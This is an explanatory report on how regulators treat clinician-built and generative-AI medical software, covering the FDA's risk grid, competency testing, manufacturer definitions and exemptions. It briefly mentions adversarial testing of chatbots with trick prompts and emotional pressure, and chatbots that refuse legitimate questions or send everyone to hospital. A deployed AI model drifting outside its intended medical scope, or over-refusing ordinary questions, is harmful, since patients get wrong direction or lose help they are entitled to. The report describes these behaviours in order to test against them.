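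**Patients as users.** The FDA is considering whether tools for patients belong higher on the grid, because patients are less able to judge an output. N12's note about unsupported lay users makes a similar adjustment, but the FDA goes further by asking the same question about generalists who use a tool meant for specialists. It also suggests that an output may still count as an instruction even if it adds "talk to your doctor". Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds that avoiding words such as "should" and "recommend" would not change this if the output was specific and personal enough to direct someone. A hay fever chatbot that begins with general information and ends by telling one patient which tablet to take would have moved along the axis during the conversation. The FDA may assess such tools over realistic conversations rather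 than single answers. It would also count needless referrals as errors, so a builder could not make the chatbot safe by having it send everyone to hospital.

The FDA may rate a measuring or laboratory function as riskier if the user has no way to check the number it displays, even though that number directs no action.

The FDA's grid does not assign a device class. The law firm Covington says it is not yet clear how the grid's regions relate to classes I to III, or what testing each region would require. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, notes that the FDA did not design the grid to determine whether software is a device, which class it belongs to, or what evidence it needs. The FDA's paper is less developed in this respect than N12, which does assign software to a category.

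### Testing software the way medicine tests doctors

The FDA doubts that software can be tested in the usual way, with a representative sample of inputs and outputs, when users can type anything. It is considering a "competency-based" approach modelled loosely on how medicine examines and licenses clinicians. The test would apply to "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A high score by the underlying model would not be enough, because the builder's instructions, the reference documents and the screen design all affect the answers.

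The first stage is benchmarking, which resembles a written exam. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups:

| Group | What the tests would cover |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within the intended scope; admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering information; calculations such as doses; communication |
| Generalisability | Consistent answers to reworded questions; performance across groups of patients |
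| Agentic skills, for software that carries out tasks in steps | Safe planning, noticing errors by other tools, and stopping for human approval before irreversible actions |

The hay fever chatbot most needs the test of scope. Testers would use trick prompts, emotional pressure and long conversations to try to make the software act outside its intended purpose, much as Weissman's team did with the "desperate intern". Refusing too many legitimate questions would also count as a failure. The maker would set the methods and pass marks in advance, and experts independent of both the maker and the model's developer would judge the answers. A clinician working alone could write good test questions but would need these independent experts to judge the answers.

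The second stage, clinical confirmation, resembles supervised practice. The FDA describes five methods: running the software on past patients' data, running it silently alongside real care, having actors play patients, having clinicians judge its performance on real cases, and conducting a prospective study, which not every device would need.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The maker might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. This would suit tools whose underlying model changes, but it shifts work from testing, which a doctor might finish over a few weekends, to monitoring, which continues for as long as anyone uses the tool.

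### What people told the FDA

RAPS's *GenAI* reported more than 500 comments, which gave competing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) calls the two axes a "meaningful conceptual advance" but asks the FDA to refine them and to exclude software that isn't legally a device.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups of healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for how safely these devices perform, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That is reasonable when a hospital buys a product, but it doesn't settle who should be responsible when the doctor is the developer. A doctor who built a chatbot on Replit is not well equipped to evaluate it.

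Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist at a law firm, is more sceptical about how much is new. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), she compares the grid with ISO 14971, the standard for managing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. As software becomes more autonomous, fewer people can catch an error before it reaches the patient, so harm becomes more likely. On this reading the grid, like N81, covers the chance that an error does harm but not the chance that the error occurs, which the competency tests would have to measure. Lenz also thinks that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and that the new names could confuse people. Her best objection is that the FDA discusses pass marks without explaining how a maker should specify what an open-ended product is supposed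 to do, a problem that a clinician who starts from a prompt also has.

Opinions also differ on trading early evidence for later monitoring. Innolitics, which sells help with FDA submissions, argues strongly for it because a study before release tests only one version of the model. Lenz replies, in effect, that the FDA has offered similar trades before and been reluctant to make them. In an interview with MedTech Dive, Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring but said it was still unclear whose job it is to make sure a system's performance doesn't decline.

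### The duties, and who can perform them

The existing duties apply while the FDA considers all this, and many of them hardly vary with the class. In the EU, manufacturers of class I and class III devices both need a quality management system, a clinical evaluation and a way of handling incidents, though these can be less elaborate for class I. In the US, registration, labelling and incident reporting apply in all three classes. A higher class mainly means more outside scrutiny and a need for stronger evidence. Moving a tool from class IIa to class I would therefore remove the need for a notified body but leave the builder with most of the other work.

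The table gives the main duties and marks the ones that assume an organisation.

| Duty | What it involves | Does it presuppose an organisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | Written procedures for design, testing, faults and corrections, with regular audits | Yes |
| Clinical evidence | Showing that the software works for its intended patients and purpose | Partly: a clinician can do it for a simple tool, but a large study takes a team |
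| Registration and listing | Entering the maker and the device in official databases, with yearly renewal in the US | No |
| Labelling | Accurate instructions, including the intended use | No |
| Incident reporting | Reporting deaths and serious injuries, generally within 30 days in the US and 15 in the EU, or sooner in urgent cases | Partly: anyone can file a report, but somebody has to be reachable all year |
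| Change control | Reviewing, testing, approving and recording each change, and deciding whether it needs a new submission | Yes, if approval is to mean anything |
| Regulatory expertise | In the EU, having access to a qualified person responsible for compliance | Yes, or a contract with somebody suitable |
| Keeping records | In the EU, keeping the technical file for at least ten years after supplying the last device | Yes, in practice |

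The quality management system is the clearest case. Since February 2026 the US has based its rules on ISO 13485, an international standard that European manufacturers also generally follow. Under the standard, auditors cannot audit their own work, so a doctor who works alone has to bring in someone else to comply. Change control has a similar problem. The developer of the interval calculator can test a new version and record the result, but if the same person proposes, makes and approves the change, the approval adds no further check.

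Individuals would find it harder to keep up these duties for years than to do any single task, because doctors change jobs, take parental leave and retire. A company can still receive complaints after losing its whole development team, while a clinician's tool may keep running in a browser for years after its builder has left the hospital. Ong and colleagues' second tier includes a named maintainer, which solves a small part of this problem, but most departments would be unable to keep the ten-year file.

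Registration and labelling are within anyone's reach. They are also the duties that do least to prevent a wrong dose.

### What UpDoc had to show

The insulin app UpDoc shows how these duties apply to a patient-facing product with a language model. The patient's healthcare provider first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range and the rule for adjusting the dose. Adults with type 2 diabetes then tell the app their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and doses by voice, chat or typing, and it gives them their next insulin instructions.

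The clearance letter from the FDA (2025) is dated 23 December 2025, but UpDoc announced the clearance on 25 June 2026, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. UpDoc describes the product as the first cleared medical software with patient-facing language models, yet a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA has not authorised any device enabled by generative AI. Both statements may be defensible, because the FDA may not count a product as generative AI when conventional code produces the medical output. The law firm Steptoe says that the product's language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The FDA cleared the product as a drug dose calculator and did not mention a language model in its letter or published review.

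UpDoc is in class II and came through the 510(k) route. Its predicate was d-Nav, an older insulin calculator with a keypad instead of a chat. The company had to show that the two had the same intended use and that the differences raised no new safety concerns. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists the evidence:

- **Software records.** These traced each requirement to the design and the tests, analysed the hazards, and met the standard for software whose failure could seriously hurt someone.
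- **Cybersecurity.** The company tested the product's defences, since patients' data and dosing instructions pass through the cloud.
- **Usability.** Patients with varying experience of technology and diabetes, and clinicians who would set up treatment plans, carried out the critical tasks without errors that could endanger patients.
- **A plan for future changes.** The FDA approved in advance several kinds of change, such as adding new insulins, languages and ways of entering data. Every automated test must pass before release, and the dosing logic must stay deterministic.

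UpDoc did no clinical testing, so a trial might not be the obstacle for a doctor who wanted to build a similar app. Most of the evidence was a record of how the company had specified, tested and secured its software. An AI model can produce working code in an afternoon, but it doesn't produce that record unless somebody asks for it and checks it. The filing lists a vice president for regulatory affairs and quality as UpDoc's official contact, and shows that the company hired an outside consultancy to prepare the submission. The FDA took 85 days to clear the app.

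By default, the app cannot change a dose by more than 20% at a time. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Testers can check these limits case by case because they are in the software rather than in instructions to a language model.

The kinds of change approved in the plan do not include replacing the language model, a gap that would matter to any builder who relies on another company's model. If the supplier withdrew the model, UpDoc would have to assess the replacement under its quality management system and decide whether the change required a new FDA submission. A clinician whose chatbot runs on a commercial model also faces such withdrawals, perhaps several times a year, and may learn of them from a patient.

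## Does a clinician who builds a tool count as its manufacturer?

UpDoc is clearly the manufacturer of its app, because it put its name on the app and asked the FDA to clear it. A surgeon who builds a tool often has a manufacturer's duties too, even with no company and nothing for sale. But US law exempts many clinicians who build tools for their own practice, and EU law exempts hospitals, though apparently not the individual doctors who work in them. Neither exemption covers a tool on a public website.

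### The definition, part by part

The IMDRF defines a manufacturer as the person or organisation that is responsible for designing or making a device and intends to make it available for use under its own name. The manufacturer has ultimate legal responsibility for meeting the rules wherever the device is available.

The definition sets no minimum size and doesn't require a sale, so a doctor working alone at a kitchen table can qualify.

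A clinician who gets an AI model to write the code is still responsible for the design. The definition includes people who have somebody else design or make the device on their behalf, and the IMDRF counts developing specifications as part of designing or making a device. A clinician who tells Lovable what a tool should do is developing its specifications. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) distinguishes the "author" of an app, who initiates the specifications, from the "developer", who only turns them into software, and treats only the author as the manufacturer. It also excludes companies that supply development tools, hosting or an app store. The FDA wrote this before vibe coding existed, but Replit and Lovable seem to belong with these suppliers, which leaves the clinician as the only candidate for manufacturer.

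It is harder to settle whether the builder intends to make the tool available, because the IMDRF does not explain what "available for use" means or whether the builder's own use is enough. One of its notes mentions places where a device is "intended to be made available or sold", which suggests supplying it to other people, whether or not they pay. On that reading, a tool that only its builder uses has no manufacturer. Arguably, though, a doctor who uses a tool on patients has made it available for use in the only sense that matters to the patients. The first reading is closer to ordinary English, but it does not help a patient who gets a wrong dose because of the tool.

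The last part, "under his name", identifies who is responsible for the product. Home-made tools often carry no name. But if everyone in a department knows who built the tool, it would be odd for the builder to escape responsibility by leaving their name off, and a regulator probably wouldn't accept that.

### One tool in four situations

Suppose that one eye surgeon had built the Cataract Calendar alone.

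If the surgeon keeps the software private, enters each patient's details and gives the patient the printout, nobody else receives the software itself, so there is probably no manufacturer under the IMDRF's definition.

If the surgeon emails the link to three colleagues, the surgeon has probably become a manufacturer, because other people can now use the tool.

If the hospital puts the calendar on its intranet under its own logo, the hospital is the manufacturer, and the surgeon is the person who designed it on the hospital's behalf. The hospital would not become the manufacturer if its IT department only added a helpdesk number to a page that still carried the surgeon's name. Under the IMDRF's notes, adding contact details without changing the existing labelling does not make a distributor the manufacturer.

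If the surgeon publishes the calendar on a website for any eye clinic to use, every part of the definition fits.

Someone who changes an existing device's intended use, or modifies the device without changing its use, also becomes a manufacturer if they make it available under their own name and aren't acting for the original manufacturer. Rewriting a program used to take a programmer, but a surgeon at another hospital could now ask an AI model to add an antibiotic drop to the calendar, circulate the new version under their own name that afternoon, and so take on a manufacturer's responsibilities for it.

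The IMDRF does not count someone as a manufacturer if they adapt a device for an individual patient, follow the instructions for use and do not change the intended use. A nurse who selects one patient's drops from the calendar's menu would meet this exception. But if the builder never wrote instructions, colleagues will find it harder to show that they were only adapting the tool.

### The US exemption for a clinician's own practice

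Anyone who owns or runs an establishment that makes medical devices in the US must register it with the FDA every year. Section 510(g) of the device statute, in the U.S. Code, exempts practitioners licensed to prescribe or administer drugs or devices from this requirement if they make devices "solely for use in the course of their professional practice". A matching FDA regulation, 21 CFR 807.65(d), dates from 1977 and covers licensed practitioners, "including physicians, dentists, and optometrists", who make or alter devices solely for use in their practice (eCFR, *Exemptions for device establishments*).

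A nurse licensed to administer drugs seems to fit the statute, although the regulation doesn't give nurses as an example. A practice manager or hospital data analyst fits neither the statute nor the regulation.

The FDA's software policy illustrates how the exemption applies to apps with a hypothetical Dr. XYZ, who creates an app that records heart readings from an electrode attached to a smartphone. Dr. XYZ is not a manufacturer if he or she gives the app to a patient to use for 24 hours. The same is true if Dr. XYZ lets other doctors in a group practice, including a telehealth network, give the app to their patients. But Dr. XYZ becomes a manufacturer by distributing the app and intending, through labelling or promotion, that other doctors use it generally.

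This is generous to clinicians who build their own tools. The app in the example takes heart readings from patients at home, so it is much riskier than a calculator with two date fields. The FDA still listed the policy as final in September 2026.

The FDA sets no limit on the size of a "practice", so it is unclear how far the term extends. Four eye surgeons who share a clinic are clearly a group practice, and a hospital department looks much like one, but a chain of forty hospitals does not. It is also unclear what counts as promotion. A doctor who demonstrates a tool at a conference and shares a link to it may have promoted it without selling anything.

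### What the US exemption leaves in place

Section 510(g) exempts these practitioners only from the subsections before it, which deal with registration. Their other exemptions come from regulations and from the FDA's policy, under which they fall outside the definition of manufacturer in the rules on incident reports, corrections, registration and quality systems.

| Duty or rule | Does the exemption lift it? | Basis |
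|---|---|---|
| Registering with the FDA | Yes | Statute and regulation |
| Listing the device and making a premarket submission | Yes | FDA policy |
| Reporting adverse events | Yes for the builder's own patients, less clearly for a colleague's | Regulation and FDA policy |
| Keeping a quality management system | Yes | FDA policy |
| Rules for research on people | No, they may still apply | FDA policy |
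| The tool's status as a medical device | No | The exemption covers people, not products |

The policy does not bind the FDA or anyone else, so the relief becomes less secure further down the table. A clinician who keeps no quality records is relying on the agency's current thinking rather than on a statute.

The exemption from adverse event reporting is also narrower than the one from registration. According to FindLaw, 21 CFR 803.19 exempts practitioners who make devices solely for diagnosing and treating people with whom they have a "physician-patient" relationship. If Dr. XYZ's partner gives the app to a patient Dr. XYZ has never met, that wording no longer covers Dr. XYZ, who has to rely on the policy instead.

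eCFR's *Exemption from premarket notification* may also help, because it covers a custom device that is solely for one doctor's use and that other doctors don't generally use or have access to. The device must still meet the statute's separate definition of a custom device, so keeping a tool private isn't enough to qualify.

People who make devices solely for research don't have to register with the FDA, but its rules for investigational devices may apply if they test those devices on human subjects. So a doctor could use a home-made tool on patients for years without telling the FDA, and then face more regulation for running a study to find out whether it works.

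Hospitals don't fit the practitioner exemption well, because a hospital is not a licensed practitioner. The FDA treats whoever had the original idea for an app as its manufacturer unless another entity takes over all responsibility for making and distributing it. A hospital that takes over all of that responsibility for a surgeon's tool could therefore become its manufacturer. A separate registration exemption for hospital staff applies to people who provide a service using a "previously manufactured device", and a newly built tool is not one.

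The hospital's better argument is that it isn't distributing anything commercially. *21 C.F.R. Part 807* defines commercial distribution as distributing a device that is held or offered for sale, and excludes transfers within the same company or its affiliates. That helps with rules that depend on commercial distribution, but the statute's registration duty applies to anyone who runs an establishment that makes devices, and does not mention sale. US law is therefore clearer for the surgeon who built the calendar than for the hospital that takes it over.

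### The EU exemption for health institutions

In the EU, Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation lets institutions such as hospitals make devices for their own use without following most of the Regulation. An exempt tool needs neither a notified body nor a CE mark, whereas almost all medical software would otherwise need both under Rule 11.

The conditions have applied in full since May 2021. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) explains them in its *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023). The table shows how they apply to a hospital that adopts the Cataract Calendar.

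| Condition | What the hospital would have to do |
|---|---|
| Make and use the device only within the institution, and never transfer it to another legal entity | Keep the software away from other hospitals and from patients' homes |
| Meet the relevant general safety and performance requirements | Manage the risks, including user errors such as a mistyped date of surgery, and write operating instructions |
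| Have an appropriate quality management system | Cover at least the eye unit, if not the whole hospital |
| Justify why no equivalent product on the market meets the patients' specific needs | Search for CE-marked eyedrop schedulers before building, record the result and repeat the search regularly |
| Give the national authority information on request | Be ready to explain the design, the expected benefit and how the calendar has performed |
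| Publish a declaration | Name the hospital, the calendar and its intended use, and state whether it meets the safety requirements |
| Document the design and manufacture, and follow the documentation | Record how the team built and tested the calendar, and keep the file up to date |
| Review clinical experience and correct problems | Collect complaints and incidents, and act on them |
| Not manufacture on an industrial scale | Make no more than its own patients need |

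Individual countries can also restrict particular kinds of in-house device, or require hospitals to notify the authority when they start using one.

Software can qualify as an in-house device. MDCG gives the example of software that a hospital develops for its own staff to use on site. Staff may also use it remotely, as long as no other legal entity gets access.

**Patients at home.** An app is outside the exemption if patients can use it away from the institution, for example by entering data that a doctor later reads. A symptom chatbot on a hospital's website therefore needs a CE mark. Whether the Cataract Calendar meets this condition depends on who uses it. MDCG expects staff to read the device's results within the institution but allows them to share those results with the patient, so a nurse can generate the timetable and hand over a printout. The exemption no longer applies if the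 patient types the details into the same page at home, and N12's note about lay users then also raises the calendar's category.

Several hospitals can be one legal entity if a single organisation runs them, and one hospital building can contain several legal entities. A surgeon who works at both a public hospital and a private clinic probably can't use the same home-made tool in both. This rule is very easy to break with software, because the surgeon only has to open a browser.

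Sharing the instructions for building the tool may be lawful, though. MDCG does not regard a written procedure for making an in-house device as a device itself, so one hospital can send it to another. A log of prompts is arguably such a procedure, although MDCG was not writing about prompts. The second hospital could give the prompts to an AI model, build its own calendar and claim the exemption itself. It might get quite different code, so it would have to test the result from the beginning.

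The condition on equivalent products is probably the hardest for clinician-built tools to meet, because it concerns patients' needs and many of these tools exist to save a doctor time. One of MDCG's examples of a real need is a test for children when the products on the market are only for adults. MDCG also excludes devices that a hospital makes purely for financial reasons, so an expensive subscription does not justify building a free copy.

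To justify the injection-interval calculator, a hospital could argue that patients need correctly timed injections and that its record system doesn't calculate the interval. That argument would fail if a CE-marked product did the same job for the same kind of patient and user. If a suitable product appears later, the original justification remains valid, but MDCG says the hospital should then start moving to that product.

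The Regulation doesn't define "industrial scale". MDCG suggests looking at the volume, the commercial aspects and the manufacturing process, but counting units makes little sense for a web page. MDCG also says that analysing many specimens does not by itself put a laboratory test on an industrial scale. By the same reasoning, a calculator could serve thousands of a hospital's own patients without being on an industrial scale.

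### Can one doctor be a health institution?

MDCG describes a health institution as an organisation whose main purpose is to treat patients or promote public health. The description covers hospitals, laboratories and public health institutes, but not gyms or spas. National law can affect which organisations are recognised as health institutions, so this may vary between countries.

A GP practice with a few partners and some staff looks like an organisation. A case can also be made for a doctor with a one-room practice, particularly if the practice is a registered company. A doctor employed by a hospital is not an institution. MDCG makes this distinction when it discusses new uses for CE-marked products. It says Article 5(5) applies to a health institution that changes a product's intended purpose, "as opposed to an individual healthcare professional". An individual's unapproved use of an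 existing product is mainly a matter for national rules.

Building a new tool goes further than using an existing one in a new way. According to MDCG, any product that meets the definition of a device must have a CE mark, satisfy Article 5(5), be an investigational or custom-made device, or have special permission from an authority. None of these options fits a hospital doctor who has quietly built a calculator for their own clinic. The doctor could argue that the Regulation doesn't apply because a tool nobody else can use has never been supplied to anyone. A court might agree, but asking the hospital to adopt the tool is safer.

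That request triggers every requirement in the table above. A doctor who spent fifteen minutes building a calculator would be asking the hospital to search the market, write a risk assessment and publish a declaration, so some would understandably rather not ask.

The Commission's proposal of December 2025 to amend the device regulations is not yet law, so these conditions still apply.

### The UK and Canada

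In the UK, a clinician can be a manufacturer even if the tool isn't a medical device. Two NHS safety standards cover most health IT in NHS care: DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy the software. *Medical Device Regulation*, a chapter of a UK handbook for clinicians who write software, summarises DCB0129 as treating anyone who builds software as a manufacturer.

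Both standards require a hazard log, a safety case and a Clinical Safety Officer, a named and qualified person responsible for the safety case. The handbook says that clinicians who build alone can sometimes fill this role after formal training. The standards apply whether or not a tool is a medical device, so a clinician would not avoid them by leaving the "medical purpose" out of the tool's description.

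The handbook also takes a strict view of device law, advising clinicians that if they publish a calculator on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and real clinics use it, they "have intent". That is too strict as a general rule, because someone may publish code for other programmers to inspect, and a stranger's decision to use it on patients doesn't prove what the publisher wanted. Later in the chapter, the handbook more cautiously calls such publication ambiguous and suggests taking advice. Including instructions for entering a patient's details with the code would remove most of the ambiguity.

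The handbook is an opinionated overview and not official guidance. In Northern Ireland, which follows EU device law, hospitals can look to Article 5(5).

Barreirinha and Whaley write in Healthy Debate that Health Canada's regulatory requirements and hospitals' own IT policies limit vibe coding to low-risk tools for now. They do not discuss whether the clinician is the manufacturer. A reader, Derek Ritz, replied that a chatbot that writes code is no better at meeting regulatory requirements than one that gives clinical advice. He is right, which is also why the definition of a manufacturer requires a responsible person.

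### The precedent of laboratory-developed tests

American regulators and laboratories have fought over whether professionals who make a tool for their own use are manufacturers. The dispute was about laboratory-developed tests, which are diagnostic tests that a laboratory designs and performs itself on samples such as blood or tissue. When Congress set up the modern system for regulating medical devices in 1976, these tests were typically done by hand, in small numbers, within one hospital. The FDA chose not to enforce the device rules against most of them.

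Laboratories then began to use genetic sequencing and automated equipment for their tests, and some marketed the tests across the country. In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have treated all laboratory-developed tests as devices, "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". It planned to phase in enforcement over four years. Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, reports the FDA's estimate that the rule would initially affect about 79,000 tests at 1,181 laboratories and cost a total of $12.6 billion to $79 billion over two decades.

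Trade and professional groups sued, and the central dispute was whether a laboratory's test is a device. The plaintiffs argued that it is a professional service by trained scientists. The FDA replied that the reagents, instruments and other articles that work together to produce a result form a "test system", which is a device no matter who assembles it.

On 31 March 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of a federal district court in Texas sided with the laboratories and struck down the rule. He reasoned that every term in the statutory definition of a device, such as "instrument", "machine" and "implant", refers to a physical object. A radiologist who reads an x-ray depends on a device but provides a service, and a heart operation doesn't become a device just because the surgeon uses instruments and sutures.

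The judge also relied on the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which require laboratories to have certification, regular inspections and proficiency tests several times a year. The judge wrote that CLIA would have been largely pointless if the FDA had already had authority over laboratory tests in 1988. The FDA argued that the two laws complement each other, because CLIA covers how well a laboratory performs a test and device law covers how well the test is designed. That distinction seems sensible, since a laboratory can perform a badly designed test perfectly, but it did not persuade the judge.

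The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 the FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* restored the earlier wording of the regulation. Congress has considered bills to create a new system for these tests but has passed none, so laboratories are regulated mainly under CLIA and by the states.

### Does the ruling help clinicians who build software?

It helps them less than it seems to. A surgeon could argue that planning a patient's eyedrops is a professional service within a particular doctor-patient relationship, and that the calendar is just part of providing it. The court described laboratory tests in much the same way.

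But the x-ray machine in the judge's example is still a device. The radiologist provides a service with a machine that somebody else manufactured. A surgeon who builds the calendar and then uses it is both manufacturing a tool and providing a service, and the ruling protects only the service. Software also differs from the tools on a laboratory bench, which staff assemble for one test and then put away. A finished program stays in one piece, runs without its maker and can be passed to a stranger in seconds, so it looks more like a product.

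Taken literally, the court's emphasis on physical objects would exempt every software company, as well as every surgeon, from device regulation, since software isn't a physical object. Congress evidently considered some software to be a device, because otherwise it wouldn't have needed to exclude some decision support software in 2016.

The argument that device law would duplicate existing controls is also much weaker for software. The judge could point to another regulator that already inspected laboratories under CLIA, but software has no equivalent, and nobody inspects the programs on a surgeon's laptop or sends the surgeon test cases every few months. And the decision comes from a single district court, so other courts need not follow it.

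The history of these tests may be a better guide than the ruling. They began as small-scale work within single institutions and grew into a national business while the FDA chose not to enforce its rules. When the agency tried to act, the judge objected that, under its theory, the whole laboratory sector would have been breaking the law for nearly fifty years, protected only by the FDA's choice not to enforce it. Clinicians who build tools have more protection in one respect, because Congress wrote their exemption from registration into the statute. But for quality systems, and for incidents involving a colleague's patients, they too depend on a policy that the FDA can withdraw.

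### Who the manufacturer is in each case

| Where the calendar is | IMDRF definition | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the surgeon only | Probably no manufacturer | Surgeon, exempt | No clear exemption unless the hospital adopts it |
| With colleagues in the same practice or hospital | Surgeon | Surgeon, exempt if they share a practice | No clear exemption unless the hospital adopts it |
| On the hospital's intranet, under its name | Hospital | Probably the hospital, with no exemption that clearly fits | Hospital, exempt if it meets the conditions |
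| On a public website | Surgeon | Surgeon, not exempt | Surgeon, who needs a CE mark |

The private tool is the only one that may lack a manufacturer, and only under the IMDRF's wording. In the US, the surgeon is exempt automatically, so the FDA has no record of the tool.

Surgeons who share a tool they built are the most likely to be manufacturers without knowing it, because they probably think of sending the link as a favour. The FDA anticipated this and allows for it within a group practice in the US. A European surgeon who shares a tool may put a whole department in breach of the rules, although the hospital could fix this by adopting the tool properly.

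A hospital should know that it is responsible for a tool it deploys, but the decision to deploy may have been made by one department head who approved a link on the intranet. In the EU, the hospital's public declaration is a useful check. If the tool isn't listed there, the hospital has not met the conditions and may not know that the tool exists.

The surgeon who publishes the calendar online is a manufacturer with no exemption. Making it free or adding a disclaimer that tells visitors to use their own judgement doesn't change this. The surgeon may not find out that a clinic in another country is printing timetables from the calendar until one of those timetables is wrong.

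## Do the categories predict which tools cause harm?

The harm from a clinic's eyedrop calendar depends on how badly a wrong timetable can hurt a patient and how often the calendar produces one. The IMDRF category covers the severity but mostly leaves out the frequency. Nobody seems to have compared the categories with records of harm, but the indirect evidence suggests that a category is a reasonable guide to how bad a failure would be and a poor guide to which tools will fail.

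### Severity and likelihood

The risk management standard ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of a harm's severity and its probability. For software, the probability has two parts: the chance that the program gives a wrong output, and the chance that the wrong output then hurts somebody. N12 partly covers the second, because it treats a situation as less serious if users can spot a wrong recommendation. It leaves out the first, which depends on the builder's skill, the code and how well the code is maintained.

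Suppose a category IV stroke-imaging program is wrong once in 10,000 scans, and a category I tool that a clinician built is wrong once in 20 uses. If doctors use each 2,000 times a year, the stroke program gives one wrong answer every five years and the clinician's tool gives 100 a year. Even if doctors catch 95 of those 100, the other five might each delay a patient's treatment. Over five years, that would be 25 delays compared with one wrong stroke result, and it is not obvious which does more harm.

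The omission is deliberate, because the IMDRF wants the category to reflect the risk before any safeguards. Testing a tool for six months therefore does not lower its category.

### Forty-six apps with the same job

A study of insulin calculators shows how much quality can vary within one category. For *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose*, Huckvale and colleagues (2015) searched for every English-language iOS and Android app that calculated doses of rapid- or short-acting insulin, and tested all 46 they found.

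A typical insulin calculator uses simple arithmetic. It divides the carbohydrate in a meal by the amount that one unit of insulin covers, then adds a correction if blood glucose is above its target. Suppose a patient needs one unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate and one more for every 2 mmol/L above a target of 6. For a 60-gram meal and a glucose reading of 14, the dose is 6 units plus 4, or 10 in total. If the patient types 600 grams by mistake, the same formula gives 64 units, which could be fatal, so a well-designed app would reject the entry.

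| Problem | Apps affected |
|---|---|
| Did not check whether the numbers entered were plausible | 42 of 46 |
| Did not document the formula | 32 of 46 |
| Calculated a dose with one or more values missing | 27 of 46 |
| Used ambiguous terms | 22 of 46 |
| Did not update the dose correctly when the inputs changed | 17 of 46 |
| Could recommend an inappropriate dose, for any reason | 31 of 46 |

Only one app had none of the problems that the researchers looked for. Paid apps were not significantly better than free ones.

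All 46 apps did the same job for the same kind of user, so N12 would put them all in one category. That category is II if we follow the IMDRF's insulin example, or III if we apply its note about unsupported lay users. Either category would have correctly placed insulin calculators above migraine scores in a regulator's priorities, but it would not have helped a patient find the one good app.

Huckvale and colleagues tested apps rather than following patients, so they could not count injuries. The apps also long predate vibe coding, so bad medical software is not a new problem. But a beginner could easily miss most of the same faults today. A doctor who tries a new calculator with five ordinary meals will get five correct doses, and may never think to leave the glucose field blank.

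### What clinicians manage to build

The best evidence that AI helps doctors build software comes from a randomised trial. In *The effectiveness of large language models in medical AI research for physicians* (2025), researchers gave 64 junior ophthalmologists two weeks to complete a project on identifying cataracts automatically, with minimal help from engineers. Half could use ChatGPT-3.5.

| Outcome | With ChatGPT-3.5 | Without it |
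|---|---|---|
| Completed the project | 87.5% | 25.0% |
| Completed it with no assistance | 68.7% | 3.1% |

The difference is large, especially for such an old model. The researchers then took the AI away for two weeks and assigned a new project. Of the participants who had succeeded with ChatGPT, 41.2% completed the new project without it. In a survey, 42.6% of participants said they were afraid of repeating information without understanding it.

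The trial's main outcome was whether participants finished, not whether their tools were safe to use on patients. Finishing has become much easier since then. The trial shows that doctors no longer need engineering skill to build tools. That requirement used to act as a crude filter, because a doctor who couldn't program had to involve someone who could.

*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) tested participants on a platform built to hide the source code, so that they could work only by prompting. People with better results in computer science and better writing skills did better. Two clinicians with different skills can therefore get tools of different quality from the same product, and N12 has no place to record this.

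Ong and colleagues write that their own group's work on clinicians with little or no coding experience "demonstrated early promise" in the clinicians' ability to develop health apps, "although with important caveats". Their guide gives no numbers and does not list the caveats, so this adds little to the evidence from the trial. They also warn that beginners may become overconfident in what they have built.

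Research on programmers supports the warning about confidence. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi cite a 2023 experiment on programming tasks where security mattered. Participants with an AI assistant left more security holes in their code than those without one, yet thought their code was safer. They also cite a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks, some with AI and some without. The developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. That trial used early-2025 tools and measured speed, so it is weak evidence about safety in 2026. Still, if experienced developers can misjudge their own work this badly, a doctor's impression that a tool "works fine" is little evidence that it does.

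### Four doctors and a physicist

Published accounts by individual builders give a better idea of what happens after the first working version.

In November 2026, Loading Dose AI's *The demo works. That's the easy part* (2026) reported that a cardiologist had built a working patient app in a week with an AI coding tool, then written in the journal *NEJM AI* about what the demo left out. The newsletter's summary doesn't name the cardiologist, but the description fits Michał Nedoszytko, who practises in Belgium. According to ICT&health's *Doctors can now turn ideas into working AI tools in days* (2026), Nedoszytko took seven days to build an app for patients to use after a visit, and came third in a hackathon with 13,000 applicants.

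Nedoszytko is not a typical clinician, though. He told ICT&health that he had worked in computer science for more than 20 years and had already built electronic record systems. Anthropic (2026), which organised the hackathon, lists "why engineers matter more, not less" as a topic of his talk about the app. If he did write the *NEJM AI* article, it shows how much work remains after a week, even for a doctor with decades of software experience.

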